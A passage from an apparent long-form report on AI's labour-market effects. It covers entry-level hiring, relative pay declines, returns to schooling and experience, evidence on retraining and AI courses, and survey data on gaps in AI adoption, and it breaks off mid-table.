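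Even a small saving could do a lot of harm to one group. Suppose an employer with 1,000 staff, including 100 recent graduates, turns a 2% saving into 20 fewer jobs. Spreading the cut evenly would shrink each group by 2%, but making it entirely by hiring fewer graduates would shrink the graduate group by 20%. The gap in the payroll data is therefore small enough for AI to explain, if employers make nearly all of their savings by hiring fewer entry-level workers.

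### Lower pay in exposed occupations

AI could also reduce pay without reducing the number of jobs. Azar and colleagues looked for this effect in US industries that depend on knowledge work, including information, finance and professional services. They compared pay in jobs at the 90th percentile of AI exposure with pay in jobs at the 10th.

| Measure of pay, after inflation | Change since 2022 in highly exposed jobs, relative to less exposed ones |
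|---|---|
| Median hourly pay of all workers, 2025 | −4.9% |
| Pay offered in job advertisements, 2026 | −8.7% |
| Estimated starting pay in new positions, 2026 | −10.8% |

These are relative changes, so if pay in the less exposed jobs had risen by 5%, a relative fall of 4.9% would mean that pay in the exposed jobs had barely changed. Pay for new positions probably fell further than the average because it is easier for employers to offer newcomers lower pay than to cut the pay of existing staff.

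By 2026, starting pay was about 7.5% lower in highly exposed junior positions and 3.2% lower in mid-level ones, while the estimate for senior positions could be due to chance. Among people in junior positions, pay fell for those over 40 as well as for younger workers, and the estimated fall was largest for those over 40.

The annual rate at which workers in exposed jobs moved straight to another employer also fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level. These workers were no more likely to leave for a long spell without work. Azar and colleagues conclude that outside offers have become scarcer, which lets employers pay less without losing staff. This may help explain why AI users don't earn more, since it is harder to win a raise by threatening to leave when other firms are hardly hiring.

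In the study, workers who listed generative AI skills on their online profiles had starting pay about 8% to 9% higher than others in the same occupation, firm and city. But when the share of workers listing such skills rose by ten percentage points, starting pay for the whole group was about 1.2% lower. Workers with AI skills can therefore gain relative to their colleagues even as pay for the group falls. For example, if pay in an occupation falls by 10% and AI skill adds 8%, a skilled user still earns about 3% less than before. Neither figure establishes cause and effect, because people choose what to put on their profiles, and stronger candidates may be more likely to mention AI.

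Many checks support the direction of the main result, but its size is less certain. Azar and colleagues give extra weight to some occupations to make the exposed and less exposed groups more comparable. The same difference in exposure is associated with an average fall in hourly pay after 2022 of about 4.6% with those weights, but only about 1.3% without them.

### Why the payroll study finds no change in base pay

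Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in pay between more and less exposed occupations. Their data cover only base salaries, so they would miss cuts to bonuses, overtime or share awards, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. A change in the mix of workers could also hide a decline in pay. If a firm with two juniors on $50,000 and two seniors on $100,000 doesn't replace a junior who leaves, average pay rises from $75,000 to about $83,000 even though nobody got a raise.

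To account for the changing mix of workers, the payroll study looked separately at people who stayed with one employer and people who had just joined. Pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs for those who stayed, but starting pay for young recruits had no clear relationship with exposure. The finding on starting pay contradicts Azar and colleagues, who found the largest falls there.

Differences in the types of firm studied don't explain the conflict either. ADP's sample leans towards large employers, and Azar and colleagues found larger falls in pay at large firms, so the payroll data should have shown the decline more clearly. However, Azar and colleagues compare jobs within the same firm and year, and only in knowledge industries, while the payroll study compares pay between broad groups of occupations across the economy. Azar and colleagues' main measure of starting pay is also partly estimated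 from job titles, locations and other details. The fall in advertised pay is harder to dismiss because those figures come directly from employers' offers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest two reasons why pay might have stayed flat. Wages may adjust slowly, or AI may be taking over simple tasks in some occupations and expert tasks in others. In Autor and Thompson's account, the second would push pay in opposite directions and leave the average about the same. A modest relative fall in pay seems more likely than no change, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that young people are getting fewer jobs.

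### What schooling and experience are worth

Average pay can also stay flat while AI changes which workers earn more. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) distinguishes between codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, and tacit knowledge, the judgement they gain through practice. It approximates the first by years of schooling and the second by years since leaving school.

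In their model, a worker combines judgement with codified knowledge, and AI adds to the codified knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a graduate has 12 units of codified knowledge and a colleague without a degree has 8. Their judgement is equal, and pay is proportional to the square root of the product of the two inputs, so the graduate earns 22% more. If AI then gives each of them another 8 units, they have 20 and 16. Both become more productive, but the graduate's pay advantage from schooling shrinks to 12%.

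Experience works differently, because AI has two opposing effects on it. If judgement and codified knowledge complement each other, having more codified knowledge makes judgement more valuable. A lawyer with instant access to every precedent benefits more from knowing which ones matter. But some experience consists of routines for older tools, which lose their value. The change in what another year of experience is worth, for someone who already has *X* years, is

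Δθ × g(X) − ΔΩ × q′(X).

Here Δθ is the rise in the importance of judgement, and g(X) is the proportion by which another year of experience improves a worker's judgement. ΔΩ is the loss in value of old routines, and q′(X) is how much another year adds to a worker's stock of those routines. People learn fastest at the start of a career, so g(X) is largest then and the first term can outweigh the second. Later in a career, the second term can be larger.

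Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested this with US survey data on earnings from 2018 to June 2026, comparing the most exposed quarter of occupations with the least exposed. They report the results in log points, which can be added across years. For small changes, one log point is almost the same as 1%.

Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling raised pay in exposed occupations by about 7.5 log points. That return then fell by 0.55 log points relative to less exposed occupations. This drop would reduce the pay gain from four years of university from about 35% to about 32%.

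| Years since leaving school | Change in the return to one more year of experience |
|---|---|
| 3 | +0.26 log points |
| 15 | No detectable change |
| 25 | −0.12 log points |

Workers with 25 years' experience still gained on newcomers overall, despite the negative figure at 25 years, because the gains from earlier years of experience outweigh it. If we add up the changes year by year, the lead over a newcomer with the same schooling grew by about 2.8 log points for someone with 18 years' experience and about 2.4 for someone with 25. This fits the steeper fall in junior pay that Azar and colleagues found.

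The changes began with ChatGPT's release, not the pandemic, and the estimates barely change when each occupation can have its own earlier returns to schooling and experience. But years since leaving school are a crude measure of judgement, and the data don't show who used AI. Other changes after 2022 that made degrees less valuable in office work could produce a similar result. The model is one plausible explanation, and the study doesn't test it against the alternatives.

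### Anthropic's own staff and its customers

Two studies by Anthropic show what these changes can look like inside companies. Anthropic sells the AI agents involved, so it benefits when other firms believe agents can do a great deal of work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026) reports that researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the motives for the first study, which came out ahead of an expected stock market listing.

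*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, the agents working directly with employees worked six times as many hours as the employees did. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study's figures on hiring. Since early 2025, the junior share had fallen from 27% to 9% among new technical staff and from 21% to 14% among all technical staff.

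Anthropic tripled in size over roughly this period, so the number of juniors may have risen even though their share fell. If its technical departments also tripled, 21 juniors among 100 staff would have become 42 among 300. A company growing this fast may also want experienced people for reasons unrelated to AI. But in an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study.

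Wilmers and colleagues also found that Anthropic's hiring managers were putting more emphasis on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical expertise. Agents produce more than people can check. Even employees outside the technical departments would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. If what a firm lacks most is people who can decide what deserves attention, an applicant who is only good at getting output from Claude adds little.

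The second study, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), is based on interviews with people at 58 US companies that use Claude. According to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, two-thirds of the companies had hired less because of AI, nine had cut back on outside contractors, and only two had eliminated jobs and laid people off. As Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, the researchers chose the companies for variety, so the two-thirds figure may not hold for US companies in general.

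The interviews also suggest that when AI saves time, the company gets most of the benefit. Among uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, but only 7% directly benefited employees. One executive found that staff who had adapted successfully were hiding how much time they saved because they wanted to spend ten hours a week walking their dogs. They could keep that free time only while their employer didn't know about it.

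Some firms are trying to preserve a way for newcomers to enter the profession. At one law firm, AI now writes the first draft of some documents, and junior lawyers review these drafts with senior lawyers so that the juniors still develop judgement. This takes up senior lawyers' time, and the firm gets the full benefit only if the juniors stay.

### Missing out on a first job

Failure to adapt to AI is an unlikely explanation for the job losses. If employers were mainly getting rid of people who wouldn't learn the tools, departures from exposed occupations should have risen, and 45-year-olds should have been hit at least as hard as 23-year-olds. Instead, the losses are concentrated among people who were never hired, and who may never have had the chance to use AI on real work. The payroll data don't show who is good with AI, however, so they can't rule out that AI skill affects a young person's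 chances.

The experiments with recruiters suggest that AI skills may still help an applicant get one of the remaining jobs. But as with the thirty translators, learning to use AI doesn't bring back the jobs an employer has cut.

Missing a first job could also have lasting effects, as Ana's promotion did. People develop judgement through practice on the job, and if Levy Yeyati and colleagues are right, the early years of that practice are now worth more than they used to be. A two-year delay in finding a first job delays that learning by two years, however skilled the graduate has become with AI in the meantime.

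How much this matters depends on what these graduates do instead. Young people's employment in less exposed occupations grew by 10%, and some of those workers would probably have taken office jobs a few years ago. If they earn and learn as much in their current jobs, they may have lost little. The payroll study doesn't report what happened to the people who would otherwise have been hired, so it doesn't show whether they just took different jobs or suffered a lasting loss.

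## Whether continued learning protects workers from displacement

People whose jobs are at risk from AI often hear that they should keep learning. An opinion piece in the Miami Herald complains about how vague this advice tends to be. It cites a consulting firm that recommended "AI fluency" together with human qualities such as creativity and ethical judgement, which the writer didn't consider a "transition plan for laid-off workers". For the advice to protect someone, four premises have to be true:

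1. Workers at risk can learn the new skills.
2. The skills raise their pay or keep them in work.
3. Demand for the skills lasts long enough to repay the cost of learning them.
4. AI doesn't soon take over the new work too.

Studies of retraining test the first two premises fairly well, but mostly among people who had already lost a job or earned little. The results therefore show more about how well learning helps people recover than about whether it would have saved their old jobs.

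### Going back to college after losing a job

*Should We Teach Old Dogs New Tricks?* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2003) followed more than 65,000 people in Washington State who lost jobs in the early 1990s after at least three years with the same employer. It linked 14 years of earnings records to the records of 25 community colleges, which offer courses of up to two years. About 15% of these workers completed courses around the time they lost their jobs, and more than half of those students were 35 or over.

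An academic year of study raised long-term earnings by about 8% for men aged 35 and over and about 10% for women of that age. Younger students gained about as much per year, and the gains showed no sign of fading. So the first two premises held for many mid-career workers, at least those who enrolled.

Older workers were less likely to enrol, however, and the ones who did may have been those with most to gain. In *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* (2005), the same three economists explain why using a simple formula for the value of a course:

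δ × (1 − (1 + r)^(−N)) / r − C.

Here δ is the extra pay per year, N is the number of years the worker will receive it, r is the interest rate after inflation, and C is the cost, including earnings lost while studying. Suppose a course costs $10,000 and adds $2,000 a year, and the interest rate is 2%. The course is worth a net $40,000 to a 30-year-old who will work for another 35 years, but $15,700 to a 50-year-old who will work for another 15. The 50-year-old would need almost twice the annual gain for the course to be worth as much. Equal gains among students therefore don't show that the 50-year-olds who did not enrol would have gained as much.

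These workers were not randomly assigned to college either, so Jacobson and colleagues checked whether their method found "effects" of college before people had enrolled. The results suggested that their estimates could be wrong, but were as likely to be too low as too high.

Even if the estimates are right, the gains are small compared with what people lose. In earlier research in Pennsylvania, the same economists found that long-serving workers who lost their jobs were still earning about 25% less than expected five years later. They had also lost their seniority and knowledge that was useful only to their old employer, and a course can't restore either. According to Brookings (2016), most of the displaced workers who went to college trained for only about half an academic year. If a full year raises earnings by 8% to 10%, half a year would raise them by 4% or 5%.

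Jacobson and colleagues estimated that fully restoring the earnings of a worker whose annual pay had fallen from $30,000 to $25,000 would require an investment of more than $70,000, made up of roughly $30,000 for 20 months of training and $40,000 in lost earnings. The typical public programme invested about a tenth of that.

Whether retraining is a good investment also depends on how much students lose in earnings while they study. For older workers, Jacobson and colleagues put the annual return to society at about 11% if students lose no earnings. When they include their estimates of lost earnings, the return could be below 2% for men and as low as 4% for women. College therefore makes much more sense for someone with no job offers than for someone who could start work right away.

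### Short courses aimed at particular industries

Shorter training can raise pay by more than this if it leads to a specific kind of job. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four evaluations, with 6,465 participants in total, in which eligible applicants were given places at random. The programmes chose industries with good vacancies, taught people the skills those employers wanted, and helped them find and keep a job.

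| Evaluation | Participants and training | Earnings gain in year 2 | Latest earnings gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | Low-income adults; health care, IT, manufacturing and construction | 29% | No later data |
| WorkAdvance | Low-income adults; IT, health care, manufacturing, transport and environmental work | 14% | 12% after about six years |
| Year Up | People aged 18 to 24; six months of classes, then a six-month internship | 39% | 34% in year 5 |
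| Project Quest | Mostly Hispanic women; one to three years of college for health care jobs | Slightly negative, as most were still studying | 15% in year 11 |

Most participants had finished high school but had no degree. The programmes screened applicants, for example with reading and maths tests, and some required a drug test. The results therefore apply to fairly motivated people with basic skills, and might be worse if the programmes took everyone. Programme quality also mattered. One of the four WorkAdvance providers had little effect on earnings, while Per Scholas, which trained people in New York for IT jobs, raised them by 26% in the second year.

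The courses worked mainly by getting people into better-paid jobs. At first, trainees were also a few percentage points more likely to be employed, but that advantage had disappeared by the third year for Year Up and by the fifth or sixth for WorkAdvance. Protecting workers from displacement would require improving their long-term chances of having a job, and even some of the most successful training programmes did little to improve those chances.

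Some trainees may also have gained by taking jobs that other people would have got. If an employer has ten vacancies and a programme trains ten good applicants, ten others may miss out. Katz and colleagues think this is less of a problem in industries that are short of workers. They cite a French experiment in which help with job hunting displaced other applicants where unemployment was high but not where it was low.

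### Trainees from jobs exposed to AI

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, studied people who trained through the main US public programme for job seekers between 2012 and 2023. They matched the trainees, who accounted for about 108,000 periods of training, with similar people who received only help finding a job. Before training, the trainees earned about $40,000 a year in 2010 dollars. Those from AI-exposed occupations had often been cashiers, office clerks or customer service representatives. The least exposed were mostly manual workers, such as movers and packagers, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025).

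After training, people from exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches, a gain of roughly 14%. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained somewhat more. Among trainees from exposed occupations, those who aimed for another highly exposed occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than the group's average.

A newer version of the paper by Hyman and colleagues adds data from 2024. The gain for people from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022 to 2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute this mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to more courses in skills that complement AI. For these workers, moving to less exposed occupations seems to have paid better than training for jobs AI could affect.

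The study doesn't show that learning to use AI was a mistake, because its exposure scores don't measure whether anyone in a job uses AI. A former cashier who trained as an office clerk would count as aiming for exposed work even if they had never used a chatbot. The main scores also date from research published in 2018. The trainees had fairly low incomes, so the results may not apply to lawyers or software developers.

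Jacobs and Canedy (2026) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, using about 23 million records of the same public system. After taking part, 27% of people were in their old occupation and 45% in their old industry, and most were doing work about as routine as before. Older participants succeeded less often. Apprenticeships had the best results but made up only about 2% of training in 2023–24.

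The two studies differ partly because only about 5% of the people in Jacobs and Canedy's data received any training. The rest mostly got help finding a job, so the low rate of career change is weak evidence against retraining. Jacobs and Canedy also had no comparison group. They measured routine work instead of exposure to AI, so someone who left a warehouse for an office could count as safer from older machines while becoming more exposed to AI.

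Other studies give reason to doubt the large gains that Hyman and colleagues found. Earlier randomised trials of public training detected no significant improvement in employment or earnings, and ten-year evaluations suggest that the current programme's retraining didn't improve outcomes either. Hyman and colleagues' main estimates include only people with earnings in every quarter they examined, and cover only three quarters afterwards. Caseworkers also help decide who gets training, and may choose the people most likely to succeed. The randomised trials are therefore a better guide to what an average public course achieves. Hyman and colleagues' comparison between types of target job is somewhat more trustworthy, because any bias that inflates both groups' gains equally would cancel out.

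Many exposed workers are better placed to change jobs than these trainees were. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* rates occupations by characteristics that help people change jobs. Of the 34.7 million US workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 23.9 million were in occupations with above-average ability to adapt, while 3.3 million were poorly placed to adapt. But these ratings only predict who could cope, and nobody has yet observed most of these workers trying to change careers.

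### How long the new skill stays useful

The third and fourth premises depend on the future, so past results provide only indirect evidence. In the formula for the value of a course, N ends when the worker retires or when the skill stops earning extra pay, whichever comes first. For the same $10,000 course that adds $2,000 a year:

| Years the extra pay lasts | Value of the course after costs |
|---|---|
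| 4 | −$2,400 |
| 10 | $8,000 |
| 15 | $15,700 |
| 35 | $40,000 |

The course breaks even after a little over five years. If AI takes over the new work in year four, the student would have been better off not enrolling. Younger students also lose their advantage when a skill is short-lived, because a 30-year-old and a 50-year-old both get only four years of extra pay. Long courses are especially risky, since they cost more and the job market has more time to change before the student graduates.

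The gains from the industry programmes lasted. Project Quest's graduates were still ahead 11 years after they applied. Katz and colleagues point out that if the training had merely exploited a temporary shortage, its benefit should have faded as other people entered the occupation. Good programmes can also change what they teach. Per Scholas taught computer repair and refurbishment in the early 2000s and a wider range of IT skills by the 2010s, with large gains both times.

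But those trainees entered health care, IT and manufacturing before there were AI agents. A human competitor needs months or years to learn a new occupation, but an improved model can become available to every employer on the same day. The American Enterprise Institute's *De-Skilling the Knowledge Economy* (2025) warns that AI changes too quickly for forecasts about jobs and skills to stay accurate for long. This makes it risky to choose a course from a list of skills that AI supposedly can't replace.

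Retraining may also work less well when more people need it. Hyman and colleagues found that the gains came mostly from years when employers were short of staff, and suggest that firms become more willing to consider applicants with unusual backgrounds when staff are scarce. If AI displaced many office workers at once, they would compete for the same openings. However, a review of more than 200 evaluations, which Hyman and colleagues cite, suggested that programmes for job seekers work better when unemployment is high.

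### Courses in using AI

A short AI course avoids much of the risk of a long one, and people want such courses. Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026) describes a New York Fed survey from November 2025. About 38% of workers said AI training was important to them (Tech.co's *Study*), but only about 16% said their employer offered it (the news article *Workers who want AI training the most are using it the least*). People without a degree were among those who valued training most but among the least likely to have access to it.

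There is much less evidence on whether the courses work. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap at an AI training day. Everyone had Microsoft's Copilot assistant. One group learned about its features, and the other learned to treat it as a "thought partner" that needs context and feedback. Each person then wrote a response to concerns about AI at the company. The "thought partner" training was associated with better documents, but only among the best ones.

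In an earlier task that day, pairs of employees wrote a plan together. Some had to discuss the plan on a video call and then ask Copilot to draft it from the transcript. These pairs produced far fewer documents, and worse ones, than pairs who worked however they liked. Many never managed to hold the call or use Copilot together as instructed, so the result partly reflects technical trouble.

The experiment is weak evidence for or against training. One group attended in the morning and the other in the afternoon, so tiredness could explain some of the difference. Many participants didn't hand in a document. An AI model marked the work, and its marks were sensitive to length. Everyone received some training, so the experiment can't show whether a course is better than none. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, employs the researchers.

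*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) provides a better reason to think that AI skill is worth teaching. The study randomly assigned participants to learn a technical subject with an AI model or with traditional materials. How much people improved depended on how well they could get useful answers from the model, filter them and check them, not on their grades or what they already knew. Giving people a map of the subject's main concepts made results more equal. However, the study didn't randomly assign AI skill, so people who were good at checking answers may have had other advantages too.

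Neither of these experiments measured employment or pay, and no published randomised trial of AI training appears to have done so. In *Moving Laggards*, Alfaro (2026) registered a trial of training and reminders for employees who have AI tools but don't use them. The closest available evidence on pay is Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study, in which employers' encouragement and training were associated with much more AI use but no faster growth in pay. Employers chose whether to offer the training, however, so the study wasn't a randomised trial.

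### Learning while AI does the work

People also learn by doing their jobs, and AI could speed up this learning by explaining things or prevent it by doing the difficult parts. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio. A randomly chosen half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

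People with the AI assistant scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference that Shen and Tamkin report as 17%. They weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which was probably how they learned.

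How people used the assistant was closely related to how much they learned. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six patterns of use.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
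| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Together these figures imply that people with AI averaged about 51%, which would put those without it at around two-thirds. Most people in the three better patterns therefore learned about as much as they would have without AI. Only the last pattern looks clearly better, and just two people followed it.

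Participants also chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or may already have understood more, so the table doesn't prove that changing approach would raise a person's score. But the pattern fits Cruces and colleagues' finding that heavy users of AI did much better afterwards only if they had also put in effort.

In the experiment, programmers at every level of experience scored lower with AI, which suggests that experts also learn less when they hand over unfamiliar work. More than half of the programmers had at least seven years' experience and only four had three years or less, so the experiment doesn't show that AI harms beginners in particular. The programmers had less than an hour with Trio, though, and in a real job they might have learned it later, when something broke. Tamkin works for Anthropic, which has no obvious commercial interest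 in this result.

There seems to be no direct replication yet. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, Shen and Tamkin saw an even larger loss of learning, although AI did make people faster. Programmers in a study by Balepur and colleagues also understood their code less well after working with an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because people using agents need to think less about what to ask. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a selective review, includes other cases in which performance with AI rose while learning didn't.

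The main evidence against this comes from the customer support workers who still worked faster when their AI assistant was unavailable. They had to decide whether to use each suggestion and then deal with the customer's reply, whereas the programmers could get a finished answer without understanding it.

### Tools, fields and judgement

"Keep learning" could mean learning a particular tool, learning a field such as nursing or accounting, or gaining judgement through practice. The three take very different amounts of time, and the evidence for each differs.

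Learning an AI tool is quick, but the skill may not stay valuable. The estimated pay premium for using AI tools is small, and a new version can make part of the skill unnecessary. Learning one may still be worthwhile because it takes so little time. If a week of practice raised a $50,000 salary by just 1%, the raise would add up to a week's pay in about two years. But knowing how to use a tool doesn't give someone a new profession. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but couldn't continue without it, and the researchers compared the AI to an "exoskeleton".

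The evidence of higher pay is strongest for learning a field. The community college students and the people in the industry programmes learned enough to enter or advance in an occupation, and their gains lasted for years. The main risks are that the field may become exposed to AI and that the student may not find a job in it. A course with an apprenticeship or close ties to employers reduces the risk of not finding a job more than the risk of exposure to AI.

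Judgement may be the hardest of the three for AI to replace, but no trial has tested whether more of it protects workers, so the evidence is indirect. Early years of experience have become more valuable in exposed occupations, while the return to an extra year late in a career has fallen slightly. Workers build judgement through practice, which is hard to get from a course and which they may also miss if they ask an agent to do everything.

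The evidence therefore favours learning a field over learning a tool for someone who has to change occupation. For someone who expects to stay in their occupation, the best approach is probably to learn the tools without spending much time or money, while still doing enough of the difficult work to understand it. For example, they could write the first draft of an analysis themselves and then ask AI to criticise it, even when AI could draft it faster.

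### Who pays for the learning

Telling workers to retrain puts most of the cost and risk on them. Of the $70,000 investment that Jacobson and colleagues described, $40,000 was lost earnings, which free tuition wouldn't cover. The worker also bears the loss if the new occupation shrinks. An employer that replaces staff with AI keeps the savings and may never pay the costs its former employees face.

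Employers have good reason to pay for training in their own systems, but less reason to pay for training in skills that other firms would value. Katz and colleagues explain that a firm gets only part of the benefit of teaching such skills if the worker later leaves for a competitor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $5,000 course makes an employee worth $3,000 a year more to any firm, and that the employer keeps half of this while the employee stays. If the employee leaves after two years, the course has created $6,000 of value but the employer has received only $3,000. The firm may therefore turn down a course that is worth more than it costs. It has even less reason to retrain people it is about to lay off.

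Governments can fund training that firms won't, and they recover some of the money through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. Per Scholas cost about $4,500 more per person than the services participants would otherwise have used, and raised participants' earnings by almost $29,000 over five years. Katz and colleagues cite projections that WorkAdvance, Year Up and Project Quest would each return more in taxes than they cost if participants' gains lasted for the rest of their careers.

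However, governments spend far too little to compensate most displaced workers. Jacobs and Canedy report that about 200,000 Americans a year receive training vouchers, which cost about $500 million in total, or $2,500 each. LaLonde and Sullivan (2010) estimated that one to three million long-serving US workers lose their jobs every year. Giving even one million of them the $30,000 of training in Jacobson and colleagues' example would cost $30 billion, 60 times the spending on vouchers, and replacing their lost earnings would cost another $40 billion.

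Public training has a mixed record, so more money wouldn't make every course work either. Some of that money might do more good as wage insurance, which tops up people's pay when they take a worse-paid job. Jacobs and Canedy cite evidence that wage insurance in a US programme for workers hurt by trade may have raised both employment and long-term earnings. It pays out whichever occupation people move into, so it would still help those who retrained for work that AI later took over.

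## How quickly gaps in AI use and AI skill close

Most office workers could try a chatbot today, whereas learning a new occupation can take years. If those who haven't tried one are just late, the gap between them and AI users should shrink as they start. But if something is keeping them from starting, the gap could last as long as that obstacle does. Surveys that repeat the same questions over time can help distinguish these cases, though they measure use much better than skill.

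### Who uses AI at work

Estimates of AI use depend on what counts as use. In Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes results from Bick and colleagues' survey, 40.5% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs in August 2026, down from 45% in May. Nordqvist (2026), *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports a similar figure, 40.7%, for November 2025. Each survey round covers roughly 3,500 workers, so a swing of two or three points could easily be chance, but a 4.5-point fall is less likely to be. Growth may have paused, or the May figure may have been unusually high.

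Gallup asks how often people use AI of any kind in their role. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that in February 2026, half of US employees used it at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week, and 13% daily. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) describes another Gallup study, which also found that 28% used AI at least weekly and that 54% had not used it at work.

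AI use differs a lot between groups. The table combines the New York Fed's survey with three others. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,275 American workers online in the summer of 2026. *AI at Work* (2026) is a poll by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and the polling firm Ipsos. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) analysed interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024.

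| Survey | What counts as use | Higher-use group | Lower-use group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty Street Economics | Any in the past year | College degree: 59% | No college degree: 23% |
| Liberty Street Economics | Any in the past year | Earning over $200,000: 66% | Earning under $50,000: 16% |
| Lazer and colleagues | Monthly | Graduate degree: 74% | High school only: 30% |
| Groundwork Collaborative | Monthly | White-collar: 54% | Blue-collar: 21% |
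| Henseke | Any | Men: 14% | Women: 10% |
| Henseke | Any | Most exposed fifth of occupations: 25% | Least exposed fifth: 1.5% |

These groups overlap, so some of the gaps may have the same cause. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) tried to measure each gap separately, using a survey of 5,512 Korean workers from May and June 2025. About 52% had ever used generative AI for work, and 37% had done so in the past week. Among otherwise similar people in similar occupations, those in their twenties were 32 percentage points more likely to use it than those in their fifties. People with a four-year degree were 13 points more likely to use it than those with a high-school education, and men were 7 points more likely than women. Income made no clear difference after accounting for the other factors, which suggests that high earners use AI more because of their jobs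 and education, not because they can better afford it.

Occupation doesn't fully explain the gender gap either. In Europe, the gap was concentrated in the most exposed occupations, where AI should be most useful. Henseke also cites Danish research that found a 16-point gap in 11 exposed occupations, which persisted among colleagues with the same mix of tasks.

Age, sex, race and education explain little of the variation in AI use among people who do the same task. Bick and colleagues found that the task itself explains about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding these traits raises this to 13%, but adding the identity of the worker raises it to 44%. Some people use AI for much of their work and others for almost none of it, for reasons that could include their beliefs, habits and employer.

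*AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that AI users also tend to have had better jobs to begin with. Only 41% of US workers have what Gallup calls a "quality job," which offers fair pay and benefits, a safe and respectful workplace, chances to grow, a say in decisions and a sustainable schedule. So if AI improves careers, most of the early benefit will go to people who were already doing well.

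### Gaps in points and gaps in ratios

A widening gap doesn't prove that the slower group is shut out. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. If two groups follow the same curve but the second starts, say, two years later, the gap between them widens at first and then closes.

| Year | Early group | Late group | Gap in points | Ratio |
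|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 2% | 10 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 50% | 12% | 38 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 73% | 27% | 46 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 88% | 50% | 38 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 98% | 88% | 10 | 1.1 |

The gap in points more than quadruples before it closes, even though the late group is never more than two years behind and the ratio between the groups falls throughout. If the ratio rises or the delay gets longer, the groups are really moving apart.

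Makridis's Gallup data, which run from 2023 to early 2026, track frequent AI use, meaning at least a few times a week. Among senior leaders, it rose from 16% in 2023 to the low 40s in late 2025. Among employees who manage nobody, it rose from 8% to the low 20s. The gap grew from 8 percentage points to about 20, but leaders were still about twice as likely to use AI frequently. In spring 2025, employees who manage nobody were about where senior leaders had been two years earlier, and by the end of the year they were about 18 months behind. These data suggest that they are adopting AI later than leaders, but that the delay isn't growing.

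The gap in AI use between income groups looks worse. In 2023, between 8% and 11% of workers in most income groups used AI frequently. By early 2026, the share ranged from 19% in the lowest-income households to 46% in the highest-income ones, so the gap has widened in both percentage points and ratio. Occasional use varied much less with income, which suggests that better-paid workers are ahead mainly in using AI habitually.

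Other gaps have begun to close. About 21% of private-sector employees and 15% of federal employees used AI frequently in spring 2025, compared with about 29% and 25% by early 2026. That gap narrowed both in percentage points and in proportion. During late 2025, office and administrative workers fell further behind computing staff in percentage points, but their use grew faster proportionally. In personal care jobs, however, frequent use was below 15% and had fallen slightly.

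These figures cover individual groups in one country, and the European and Korean results each come from a single year. In Anthropic's data, US states that started late also appear to be catching up, though more slowly than before.

Gallup surveys many of the same people repeatedly, so Makridis could also see who started using AI and who stopped. The table shows how often people in each group used AI the next time they answered. "Rarely or never" means once a year or less.

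| Previous answer | Rarely or never | Occasionally | Frequently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely or never | 75% | 16% | 8% |
| Occasionally | 18% | 55% | 28% |
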